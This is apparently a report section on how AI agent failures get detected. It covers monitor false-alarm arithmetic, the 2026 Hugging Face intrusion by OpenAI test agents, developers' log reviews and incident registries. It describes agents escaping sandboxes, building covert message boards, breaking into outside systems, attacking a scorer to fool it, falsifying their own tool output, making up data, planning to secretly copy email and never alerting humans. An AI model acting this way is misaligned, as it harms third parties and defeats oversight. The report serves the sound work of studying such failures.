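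Manual approval can also expose credentials. When a Claude Code user approved a command with "Yes, and don't ask again", the program saved the exact command, including any password in it, to a settings file. In November 2026, Cybernews' *AI agents are leaking their owners' secrets on GitHub* reported that Apiiro, another security vendor, had found 2,539 secrets in public copies of these files on GitHub. They included a production database password and the owner's password for a database of medical records.

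Claude Code does tell Git, the program that tracks changes to code, to ignore the settings file, but that instruction is stored on the developer's machine and isn't shared with the project. In 539 of 1,105 repositories with exposed secrets, Claude had co-authored the commit (the saved change) that altered the file. Common scanning tools often missed the secrets because they search for the distinctive formats of access keys, and a password typed into a command can look like any other word.

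Apiiro and NordLayer both have products to sell, but Apiiro's count of exposed secrets comes from public files, so others can check it. Those files can't show how many of the secrets anyone misused.

An agent could instead stop and ask. In Anthropic's study, Claude Code was asking for missing credentials or access in 12% of the cases where it stopped itself. If the agent in NordLayer's case had asked when it couldn't find its configuration file, the user could have given it the one setting it needed.

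### Why rare failures swamp a good detector

Since users can't read everything, companies turn to automated monitoring. This can work well for common failures, but when failures are rare, false alarms can far outnumber them. Suppose a company has 10 million runs, of which 100 contain a real failure. If its detector catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the other runs, it will flag 90 real failures and about 10,000 runs without one.

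It correctly flags 90 of the 100 failed runs and misses the other ten. It also wrongly flags 0.1% of the 9,999,900 other runs, which is about 10,000. Fewer than one alert in a hundred identifies a real failure. If a reviewer needs ten minutes per alert, reviewing them all takes almost 1,700 hours, or about 42 working weeks for one person.

A lower false alarm rate helps a great deal:

| Share of harmless runs wrongly flagged | False alerts | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
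|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.01% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

The table overstates how well the stricter settings perform, because its figures are based on the assumption that the detector still catches 90 failures. A detector that requires stronger evidence before it raises an alert will usually miss more failures.

This is also why a detector's published accuracy doesn't carry over from one problem to another. Yang and colleagues' detector wrongly flagged 2.2% of accurate claims, but 91% of its alerts were correct because roughly one in five claims in their sample was unfaithful, a share implied by their published rates. With the same error rates on the 10 million runs above, it would raise 87 true alerts and about 224,000 false ones.

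One way to reduce false alerts is to search fewer runs. Suppose only 100,000 of the 10 million runs ever opened a file containing credentials, and all 100 failures were among them. The original detector would raise about 100 false alerts and 90 true ones if it were applied only to those runs. This works only if the company already knows where failures are likely to be, and this search would have missed the screenshots.

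Partnership on AI warns that poorly calibrated monitoring may overwhelm users and operators or miss critical failures. A single detector can do both. Reviewers who have dismissed many false alerts are likely to pay less attention to the next one. Even a correct alert is useless if nobody acts on it, as happened before the Hugging Face intrusion.

### OpenAI's count of zero

OpenAI runs a monitor of this kind on its own staff's use of coding agents and has published figures from it, which SecurityBrief New Zealand reported in March 2026. Over five months, the system had monitored tens of millions of trajectories, the records of what an agent did during a task. OpenAI's safety and security teams reviewed the roughly 1,000 conversations that triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them because staff were deliberately trying to provoke bad behaviour. No real conversation reached the highest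 level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious problems such as coherent scheming, where an agent pursues a hidden aim of its own.

A thousand alerts over five months is manageable. If there were at least 10 million records, the monitor raised a moderate alert on at most about one in 10,000, so its false alarm rate at that level was at most a tenth of the rate in the example. The rate could be this low because the monitor is very accurate or because it is hard to trigger, and we can't tell which from the number of alerts alone.

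A count of zero alerts is ambiguous in the same way. If a monitor is expected to raise three alerts over a period, it will raise none about 5% of the time by chance, so a count of zero is reasonable evidence that the expected number was below about three. The number of failures could still be much larger, because the monitor may catch only a small share of them. Zero alerts makes more than three or four failures unlikely if the monitor catches 90% of them, but is compatible with as many as 300 if it catches 1%.

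OpenAI offered some evidence on that share. The monitor had flagged every interaction that employees separately reported through internal channels, and it found further incidents. This is reassuring about failures that a person can notice. But employees can't report failures they haven't noticed, so the comparison can't show how well the monitor catches failures that look like finished work.

The top level is also reserved for scheming in OpenAI's sense, which doesn't include a coding agent reading a password file to get a job done or claiming to have reviewed files it never opened. The monitor covered only internal coding work, so the count leaves out settings like those of the OpenAI failures of June and July 2026 described earlier, which occurred in tests or training.

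The monitor reviewed actions after they happened, so it could shorten the detection lag but not prevent them. OpenAI hopes a faster version will eventually check actions beforehand. The most useful check on the zero result would be a test in which staff plant examples of scheming among ordinary records and count how many trigger the highest alert.

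## The Hugging Face intrusion and the signals before it

The monitor that produced that count of zero did not cover the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Those agents were taking a cybersecurity test, and no customer was running them. The behaviour that led to the break-in had begun in training runs two months earlier.

Even so, OpenAI staff noticed parts of the behaviour in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July, before the breach began on 11 July. Most of what the public knows about those sightings comes from OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examines what the agents did during the attack itself. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

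### May and June: messages and a first alert

OpenAI ran its agents in separate sandboxes to isolate them from one another, but many installed software from the same internal server. On 12 May, an agent in a training run could not get a file it needed and left a note on that server asking other agents to upload it. The next day, agents that came across such notes began adding their own, and over time the server became a message board.

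On 26 May, agents used the server to reach the internet. OpenAI says that around that date an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents going online without permission. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whom the team told or what the team decided.

Also on 26 May, OpenAI agents in an unrelated run, which did have some web access, created a repository on Hugging Face using login tokens that users had left exposed online. OpenAI found no evidence connecting this with the July intrusion, which happened more than six weeks later.

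ExploitGym tests whether a model can turn a known software flaw into a working attack. On 26 June, agents working on the test gained administrator rights on the shared server. The next day, a security tool alerted OpenAI to a port sweep (a systematic search for open network connections) in its research systems. The responders correctly traced the sweep to ExploitGym and found that agents were using the server to exchange messages and to get into the network. The on-call staff then advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

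### July: the outage, the restart and the breach

The agents' traffic overwhelmed the server, which went down late on 4 July. While restoring it the next day, responders found an administrator account that nobody at OpenAI had authorised and other signs that agents had taken control. They took the server offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and started a rebuilt version with the known flaw closed off. OpenAI reported the flaw to the software's maker on 6 July and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July.

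At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents reached the internet through the rebuilt server, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. On 9 July they broke into a system belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company. At 04:38 on 11 July they first extracted internal data from one of Hugging Face's production servers. By the end of 13 July they had run their own commands on 41 of those servers and downloaded four private code repositories. OpenAI lists no internal alert between the restart and 19 July.

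Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, but most of the activity had already died down. Wijk and colleagues found that a large share of the agents on the message board, including the attack's most important coordinators, had stopped at about 01:30 on 12 July. They suspect that an outside process ended those runs, but they could not identify it.

### How the two investigations met

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. The company wrote that it had detected the intrusion earlier that week and that an autonomous AI agent had carried out the entire attack, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*.

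OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its own data. Forlini (2026) points out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI did not know about its agents' breach until a week after it happened.

At 12:03 on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool flagged unusual activity in the company's own research systems, where agents were again extending their access. This time, responders began stopping the tests within six hours, but they still had no reason to connect the activity with Hugging Face.

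The link between the agents and the intrusion emerged on 20 July, when OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored in an account on another company's service. They warned Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack. Hugging Face's investigators had also found the storage account and the name of OpenAI's server. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July.

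OpenAI's discovery depended partly on luck. The agents set off the 19 July alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, which played no part in the Hugging Face breach. If the agents had left those systems alone, OpenAI might have carried on testing. But Hugging Face also had the server's name, so it might have traced the attack to OpenAI on its own.

In its statement of 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally. The statement did not mention the May sighting, the June alert or the July outage. Its writers may not yet have known about all of them. OpenAI described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, but apparently did not reveal what its staff had seen in May and June until the report of 26 August.

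### How long it took

| From | To | Time |
|---|---|---|
| First message between agents, 12 May | First internal sighting, about 26 May | About 14 days |
| First internal sighting | Breach begins, 11 July | About 46 days |
| First internal sighting | Attribution, 20 July | About 55 days |
| First internal sighting | Public account of that sighting, 26 August | About 92 days |
| Alert traced to the test, 27 June | Breach begins | 14 days |
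| Tests resume, 7 July | Breach begins | 4 days |
| Breach begins | Hugging Face cuts the agents off, 13 July | 2 days |
| Breach begins | Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | 5 days |
| Breach begins | Attribution | 9 days |

The Hugging Face intrusion was one of the faster cases to come to light, counting from the first harmful action against the company. The company noticed within about two days and told the public within five, whereas OpenAI took about 110 days to disclose the unauthorised cryptocurrency payment. Hugging Face had good reason to look, since the attack was on its own systems. The Modal customer's case took longer to become public. Reuters reported it on 28 July, 19 days after the agents broke in.

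The 55 days are the time OpenAI took to get from seeing agents use a message board to knowing that its agents had attacked another company. They are not a detection lag in the sense used so far, because someone at OpenAI had already noticed the behaviour when they began, and faster detection in May would have made the period longer.

### Why the sightings did not add up

Different people handled the signals. An unnamed team saw the message board in May. On-call responders found it again in June and had worked out the essentials eight days before the outage investigation began. Yet during that investigation, on 5 and 6 July, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board or how much the agents' communication mattered, according to OpenAI.

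The June alert also had an innocent explanation, but it covered only the port sweep. Agents in ExploitGym are told to attack software, and OpenAI ran it without the filters that block such requests in its products, so a port sweep would look like part of the test. But the agents' task was to attack a designated target using a specified flaw. It did not call for exchanging messages with other agents or using an internal server to move through OpenAI's network.

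In July, OpenAI treated the takeover of the server mainly as a software problem. Closing the security hole and revoking the stolen access is a reasonable start against a human intruder. But this intruder was an AI agent, and OpenAI let it back in two days later by restarting the tests.

The rebuild also erased the messages but did not change the model. Most of the agents in the attack ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained while the first message board was in use. OpenAI later reviewed one of the model's training runs and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, had risen sharply as training went on. Training had also rewarded some agents for getting results by breaking into parts of their environment, which is the danger Bengio described.

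The AI Incident Database excerpts a New York Times report that two employees emailed top executives about security months before the attack and that the executives ignored them. The emails were apparently about OpenAI's safeguards in general, so the employees may have seen a wider problem, but the emails don't show that anyone predicted this attack.

### What the independent investigators found

About 1,200 agents used the new message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues estimate that around 95% of the agents involved ran on the internal research model and about 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to customers two days before the breach.

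Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI had first written, on 21 July, that the models had broken in to obtain test solutions. But Wijk and colleagues found that, within hours of starting the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any task. The agents expected the scorer to check how they had got their answers. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI had never switched on such a check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without the attack.

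Many of the agents were stuck on tasks that may have had no legitimate solution. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and 198 of them had never been solved by any model in OpenAI's testing. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents did not help raise the alarm. Many wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and at least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. But when Wijk and colleagues searched the records, they found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none of them did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it. OpenAI could give agents a way to report, but that alone would probably achieve little because so few considered reporting.

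### What the investigators could not see

METR and Redwood Research took no payment from OpenAI but accepted about $400,000 in free use of its models for the analysis. They worked on OpenAI's premises for six days over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the records they read were from 7 July or later. The May training runs, the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems and the company's response were out of scope. So no independent party has published a check of OpenAI's account of who noticed what in May and June.

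OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report. Wijk and colleagues state that, apart from the marked redactions, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that they were wary of discouraging companies from inviting investigators in, and that this affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions.

More time and data greatly changed the findings. OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit. By the second visit, the investigators had about 285 records of runs, which covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. For the third visit, OpenAI supplied more, bringing the total to about 1,300 records and the coverage to just over 90%. The investigators learned only then that some agents had falsified parts of their own records.

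Wijk and colleagues found falsified tool output in at least 96 of the records, or about 7%. All the cases they saw were small, obvious tests, but they can't rule out better-hidden ones. OpenAI reported that it had observed attempts to manipulate these records, but that none affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two reports may describe different logs, and Wijk and colleagues did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The discrepancy still needs explaining, because anyone who searches old runs for missed failures relies on those logs.

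The records were too long for three people to read, so the investigators delegated most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. These agents made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agent whose record they were reading. One analysis agent didn't make clear that another agent's misleading code submission was malicious. The investigators noticed no deliberate deception, but they aren't confident they would have caught any. The broad findings, such as the number of agents involved, are probably more reliable than the explanations of why individual agents acted as they did.

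### How clear the signals were at the time

OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* goes further, reporting that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

The June alert stands out now because of the breach, but the staff on call had to judge it without knowing about the breach, and probably among other alerts. Suppose OpenAI's hacking tests had set off 200 similar alerts in a year and only one had preceded a breach. Staff who let every test continue would have been right 199 times. If each stop delayed testing by two days, as the one in July did, stopping every time would have caused 400 days of delay, spread across many tests. With only three such alerts a year, the delays would have totaled six days, and letting the tests run would look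 careless.

OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts led to nothing. The figures it released in March come from a different monitor, the one on its staff's coding agents. METR and Redwood Research could not supply the number either, because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to be able to search training data, partly to find out how often similar incidents occurred. Judging the June decision would also require knowing which of those incidents raised an alert and what staff did next.

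The missing number matters less for some signals. Port sweeps during hacking tests may be common. But by the time the on-call staff gave their advice on 27 June, responders had also found the message board and the movement through the network. Alerts that turn out to involve both are presumably much rarer. An agent taking over an internal server, as happened on 5 July, must be rarer still. Even without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face, staff had reason to ask why agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated were working together.

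It is less clear that stopping the test in June would have prevented the breach. OpenAI stopped its cybersecurity tests in July, and the breach began four days after it restarted them. A longer pause would have helped only if someone had used it to find out what the agents were doing on the message board and whether the model had learned to do it in training.

OpenAI now also monitors agents' reasoning during training and tests. It claims the current system would have caught the activity and paged its security team more than a day before the breach. This may well be true, but OpenAI improved its methods using what it learned from this incident, so catching the same incident is a weak test of the system. A day's notice is also much less than the 14 days staff had after the June alert.

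The change in what staff must do after an alert may matter more. OpenAI now expects the people it pages about a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In June, the responders knew the alert was real and still let the test run. Under the new rule, they would presumably have had to pause it, even without knowing where the agents were heading. The rule will also interrupt harmless tests whenever a false alarm takes more than half an hour to rule out. If that happens every week, researchers will probably press for exceptions, and hacking tests are an obvious candidate because they set off alerts by design.

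## Log reviews: what developers found when they looked back

OpenAI's rule about pausing after an alert can only help with runs still in progress. By July 2026 the company also had months of records from earlier training and testing that it could have searched. In August, Fortune (2026) quoted Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, who wasn't sure why the leading AI companies didn't analyse their agents' logs. He considered doing so basic monitoring.

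In a log review, developers search stored records of past runs for failures that people missed at the time. OpenAI began a broad review after the Hugging Face breach, and Anthropic ran its own. Nearly all the cases the two companies have published come from their own tests and training runs, though many affected outside parties.

eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (2026) describes the first results, which came within days. By 30 July, OpenAI had found that agents in the same incident had also used login details exposed online to get into four accounts on four other services. OpenAI considered none of these as serious as the Hugging Face breach. On 4 August, in the *MultiState Letter to OpenAI re Hugging Face* (2026), a group of US states asked for everything the company had on those cases and on any earlier incident in which its models had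 entered a computer system without permission. The request gave OpenAI another reason to search further back.

### The Australian Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026, during an internal OpenAI evaluation, an agent researching public spending on medicines got around access restrictions on a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's AI agent breached an Australian government system* (2026), the agent reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and OpenAI found no evidence that it had opened patients' records.

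OpenAI learned of the breach on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. It told Services Australia, the government agency that runs the portal, on 10 September, 30 days later. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public about two weeks after that, roughly 14 weeks after it happened.

Better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days, but the next 30 passed after OpenAI knew. In July, by contrast, the company had publicly taken responsibility for the Hugging Face attack within a day of finding the link. Albanese objected to the delay and to OpenAI's decision to deliver the news by writing to a public mailbox.

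Early reports suggested that agents had breached four Australian government websites. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, clarified that at three of them the agents had only read public information in the normal way. An agent downloading data from a public statistics site looks like any other visitor. To spot the fourth case, someone at Services Australia would have had to notice that one visitor had reached files it shouldn't have.

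MeriTalk's *OpenAI Notifies Dozens of Third Parties About ‘Misaligned’ AI Model Activity* quotes OpenAI as saying that so many public bodies appear in its review because research tasks often send models to authoritative sources. If so, both ordinary research tasks and hacking tests can cause this kind of incident.

### Fifty petabytes

OpenAI is searching roughly 50 petabytes (50 million gigabytes) of data and expects the work to take months, according to Reuters' *OpenAI alerts more than 100 groups about rogue AI agent activity*. A program that scanned ten gigabytes per second would need about 58 days to read it all once. OpenAI can run many such programs at the same time, but someone still has to interpret each match, and a new question may require another pass.

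OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about activity by its agents by 26 September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026). A day earlier, OpenAI had said "dozens". The number didn't necessarily jump overnight, since "dozens" is vague and OpenAI was sending notices on a rolling basis.

The total of 100 organisations includes possible harms other than break-ins. OpenAI began with cases in which its models may have bypassed a security control, disrupted a service or otherwise harmed a website. *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* includes "agent spam" in the last group. This is material that agents post on other people's sites and that someone has to clean up. In one example, agents used public wiki pages as message boards. A wiki with some strange edits and a government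 portal with a bypassed restriction each count once in the total.

The review also found harm to OpenAI's own customers. On 25 September the company announced that agents in its research environment had sent training and evaluation data to outside services (*OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens*, 2026). In 53 instances, agents had posted images from ChatGPT users to image-hosting sites. The users had not opted out of letting OpenAI train on their data, but they had not asked these agents to do anything and could not watch them.

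OpenAI generally doesn't name the organisations it notifies and lets them decide whether to go public. The Australian government went public, and the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal identified a few US bodies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission. For most of the others, outsiders have only OpenAI's anonymised summaries and can't check how serious the cases were.

### Deadlines that start late

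*In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covers six incidents that OpenAI published on 16 September, the first released under a new disclosure process. The earliest dated from October 2025, about 11 months before OpenAI published it. In one incident, a model searched public GitHub repositories for exposed access keys, failed to get the information it needed and made up earnings data instead.

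Any OpenAI employee can now flag a suspected incident. The company aims to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days and one that needs a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. These targets are demanding, but they apply only after somebody flags the case, so an incident that sits unnoticed in the logs for 11 months can still meet the six-day deadline.

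Complex cases can take longer, particularly those involving third parties. That is understandable, because OpenAI has to establish what happened on someone else's system. But these are also the cases in which delay matters most to people outside the company. The Medicare breach would probably have been one of them.

OpenAI published four of the later finds in October and had flagged two of them as "critical", Forlini reported. Some people at OpenAI had expected better controls to make disclosures less severe after the Hugging Face attack. They may be right about new failures, but better controls don't change how serious the old failures still in the records are.

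Logs also contain failures that no outside party could report. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed that, a few weeks earlier, one of its agents had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient after a reset of its context, the text it works from. The agent never ran the scripts or sent an email, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. The article does not make clear whether the agent was in a test or doing real work. The only evidence of this near miss was in OpenAI's records.

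OpenAI suspects that the behaviour came from training meant to help models resist prompt injections, which are malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads. If so, a safety measure caused the behaviour, and OpenAI had a chance to fix it before anyone lost an email.

### What a live alert caught

Monitoring can reveal a failure much sooner than a later search, as another OpenAI case shows. On 20 September, an internal research model in a training run got around network filters and contacted an outside public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security incidents*. The automatic "kill switch" then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until engineers stopped it by hand.

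Fifteen minutes is far shorter than 54 days, but the two numbers are not a fair before-and-after comparison because the live monitor's figure covers only what it caught. Any other failures it missed that week would stay unnoticed in the logs until someone reviewed them.

Five days later, OpenAI announced a pause in training and testing its most capable models. Infobae reported that California's complaint alleges the pause lasted only five days and that work had resumed by 1 October. No court has tested this allegation. If it is accurate, OpenAI resumed training long before it could have finished reviewing what its models had done in earlier runs.

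### Anthropic's 141,000 runs

Anthropic reviewed about 141,000 evaluation runs. On 30 July, nine days after OpenAI took responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three real organisations during cybersecurity tests dating back as far as April. It had meant the models to attack fictional targets, but they were connected to the internet by mistake.

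Hindustan Times reports that in one case, Claude Opus 4.7 was meant to attack a made-up company but found a real one with a similar name, where it took users' data and erased records. In another, an internal research model broke into accounts unrelated to its test and then stopped. In the third, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which ended up on real systems.

Spot checks are very unlikely to find failures this rare. If each breach occurred in a single run, a random sample of 1,000 of the 141,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of including any. Anthropic had to search all the runs, or at least know which ones to check.

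In September, after the July review, Anthropic disclosed a fourth case, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 got into a third party's system, tried and failed to abort, and then read a user's personal information. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February, so the incident was probably older than the other three. Either the July review missed it, the review did not reach back that far, or Anthropic needed longer to confirm it. The company made further disclosures on 9 October.

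When California sued OpenAI in November, company spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that every major AI lab had identified the same challenge, according to The Vanguard USA. That argument is convenient for OpenAI, but the problem clearly extends beyond one company and predates the Hugging Face attack. Developers sometimes find such behavior without a scandal to prompt them. In December 2025, researchers working with Alibaba's ROME model noted that agents had tried to mine cryptocurrency and to open a hidden route through a firewall for an outside server.

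### What the affected organisations saw

India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, addressed such intrusions in an advisory on 15 October. None of the affected organisations had detected the access, and they learned of it from the developers. This can't be true of every known case, because Hugging Face detected its intruders, but it seems to fit the Medicare breach.

Much depends on the developers' reviews, because if the affected organisation doesn't notice a failure and the developer doesn't look for it, nobody else is likely to find out. The developer also decides which log entries count as a breach worth reporting to that organisation.

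By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, noticed agents probing its own website in October. Probing a site for weaknesses tends to produce odd requests, which are easier to notice than those of a visitor reading public tables. The timing may also have helped, since months of news about AI agents had by then given website owners a reason to check their traffic. Australia's government likewise began looking for other breaches only after it learned of the first.

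### "Tens of thousands" of incidents

In *Scoop*, published by Axios on 26 September, Mills (2026) reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents, by far the largest number published in this episode. Her unnamed sources told her the total could grow well beyond that.

Mills's sources counted occasions on which a model "took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic", whether or not the attempt succeeded. These included escaping a sandbox, hijacking a website, creating a message board and trying to bypass a monitor. Most were not known to have caused real-world harm, and the companies were still investigating them.

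Some of the incidents came from tests similar to red-teaming, in which a company deliberately tries to make a model misbehave. Mills doesn't say how many, so readers can't tell whether the total mainly reflects how agents behave in ordinary work or in such tests.

As one example, Mills cites Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports that the model tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs in a particular set of tests. Anthropic had designed those tasks so that the model could not solve them without escaping. Mills's sources say that companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In 300,000 runs, a rate of 1.5% would produce 4,500 escape attempts, and a combined rate of 7% across all kinds of misbehaviour would produce 21,000 incidents. Two companies with large testing programmes could therefore reach tens of thousands of incidents without any harm to outside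 parties.

The total could also change greatly depending on whether the companies count incidents, agents or actions. OpenAI's disclosure page lists the Hugging Face attack as one incident. About 700 agents took part in it, and California's complaint alleges that they took 17,600 actions against Hugging Face, Infobae reported.

For these reasons, the 80 losses of control in California's complaint can't be treated as a share of the tens of thousands of episodes in the Axios figure. The complaint concerns one company, OpenAI, and a much narrower kind of event. The larger figure still indicates the workload, because reviewers have to classify each episode to find the handful with a real victim. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, conceded that its review had "not been as fast as we would have liked".

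### A burst of disclosures dates the search

In the 11 weeks between 30 July and 16 October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed failures that had happened over almost a year.

| Case (all in tests or training) | Agent's action | Public account | Disclosure lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest of OpenAI's six cases | October 2025 | 16 September 2026 | About 11 months |
| Anthropic's first three breaches | April 2026 or later | 30 July | Up to 4 months |
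| Hospital bed data | June | Mid-October | About 4 months |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Late September | About 14 weeks |
| Cryptocurrency payment | 26 June | Mid-October | About 110 days |
| Contact with an outside chatbot | 20 September | 25 September | 5 days |

The cluster of failures reported that autumn mostly reflects when people looked for them, although someone following the news could easily have concluded that agents had suddenly become much worse. After a serious incident became public, developers searched their old records, and the results came out over the following months. Each disclosure prompted more questions from governments and reporters, which led to further searches.

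Plotting incidents by the date of the agent's action instead of the date of the announcement helps, but it can create a false trend of its own. Suppose a company's agents have ten hidden failures every month from January to June. After a breach in July, the company searches its records, which go back only to April, and finds 80% of the failures in them. In August it announces 24 incidents. Plotted by the date of the agent's action, the failures appear to begin in April, although the rate had been constant since January.

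| | Jan | Feb | Mar | Apr | May | Jun | Jul | Aug |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures that happened | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | – | – |
| Known, by date of failure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 | – | – |
| Known, by date announced | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 24 |

The agents behaved the same way throughout the period. Their failures began in April, but ordering them by announcement date makes it look as if something went badly wrong in August.

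The same doubt applies to OpenAI's list, where most of the 19 incidents published by mid-October dated from May or June. Incidents may really have increased in those months, because OpenAI was then training the research model behind most of the Hugging Face attack and agents had their first message board. OpenAI may also have searched those months most thoroughly because they came just before the breach. It could largely settle the question by publishing how many runs it searched from each month.

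Disclosures will presumably fall once the companies have worked through their backlogs. That decline won't be evidence that agents have become safer.

### What a review cannot find

Log searches can't cover deleted records, such as the messages on the agents' first board, which OpenAI erased when it rebuilt its internal server in July. Some records are also wrong. METR and Redwood Research found falsified tool output in about 7% of the records they read from the attack. A search for a particular command will miss a run in which the agent has altered the output.

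Customers' runs are a larger gap, and they involve the agents that most people will encounter. The published reviews concentrate on training and evaluation, where the developer controls the environment and keeps the logs. When a business uses a model that the developer hosts, the developer has at most a record of the calls to the model, and not even that if the customer has arranged for it not to store them. When a company downloads a model and runs it on its own machines, the developer has no logs to search.

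Even complete logs cover only the developer's own systems. They can record that an agent uploaded a malicious package but not who installed it. To learn that, the developer has to ask the site that hosted the package or the people who downloaded it.

Log reviews can also overlook behaviour that nobody thinks to search for. OpenAI initially saw the Hugging Face attack mainly as a security problem. A reviewer with that view would look for stolen credentials and bypassed restrictions, and might miss an agent that edited a wiki without breaking into anything. OpenAI added agent spam to its categories after recognising the behaviour, and there may be other categories it has not yet recognised.

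Outside reviewers could help developers find failures. In November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire to examine different parts of its work. Depending on the assessment, they will get access to training data, monitoring systems and staff. OpenAI hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

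If two teams searched the same records independently, the overlap in their findings would also give a rough estimate of how many failures both had missed. Ecologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by marking and releasing some animals and then counting how many marked ones appear in a second catch. Suppose OpenAI's team finds 40 failures and an outside team finds 30, of which 20 are the same. The outside team has found half of OpenAI's 40, which suggests that it finds about half of all failures. Its 30 would then be about half the total, which would be about 60. Together the teams have found 50, leaving about ten undiscovered.

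The estimate assumes that the two searches are independent and that every failure is equally easy to find. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true. If both teams search for the same suspicious commands, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimate will be too low. A kind of failure that neither team has thought of won't affect the estimate.

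## What incident registries count and what they miss

Public registries of AI incidents draw on overlapping sources. Kumar and colleagues collected 602 candidate events for the Agent Incident Registry, of which 115 turned out to be duplicates. They warn that the duplicates can't be used to estimate how many events nobody disclosed or found. Such an estimate depends on independent searches, but databases, reporters and security firms tend to pick up the same well-known cases.

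### How the Agent Incident Registry works

Kumar and colleagues searched 17 kinds of source, including incident databases, security advisories, companies' own disclosures, academic demonstrations, court records and the press. They included an event only if they had retrieved at least one source and could quote a sentence from it that established what happened. Another 52 leads failed this test. After merging duplicates, they had 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry* (2026) compares the project to CVE, the numbering system that gives every known software vulnerability a permanent name.

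A quotation proves only that a source made a claim, and 30 of the records rely on second-hand reports. One curator made or settled the original labels, such as who acted and whether anyone suffered harm. A second person then reviewed all 487 records but could see the existing labels, so Kumar and colleagues don't present the agreement between the two as an independent check. In 113 records, it is debatable whether the agent itself acted.

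Each record covers one event, regardless of the number of victims, so a malware campaign with thousands of downloads counts the same as one user's deleted folder. The records include both customer use and researchers' tests, and not all of them describe an agent's failure. In 69 records the AI system was the target, and in 36 a person acted on what the system had written.

Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their employer sells agent-security products, which gives it an interest in how the collection looks. They planned a corrections process independent of the employer, but it wasn't running when they froze the data.

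### Why 24% is not a risk

The main analysis covers 336 records in which a generative AI system acted as an agent. Of these, 81 (24%) involved realised harm, meaning that a real party suffered a real consequence. This figure is not the share of all agent failures that hurt someone, and splitting the records by how they came to light shows why.

| How the event came to light | Records | With realised harm | Share |
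|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in real use | 56 | 44 | 79% |
| Failure with no attacker involved | 38 | 34 | 89% |
| Vulnerability that someone reported | 164 | 2 | 1% |
| Researchers' demonstration | 78 | 1 | 1% |
| All | 336 | 81 | 24% |

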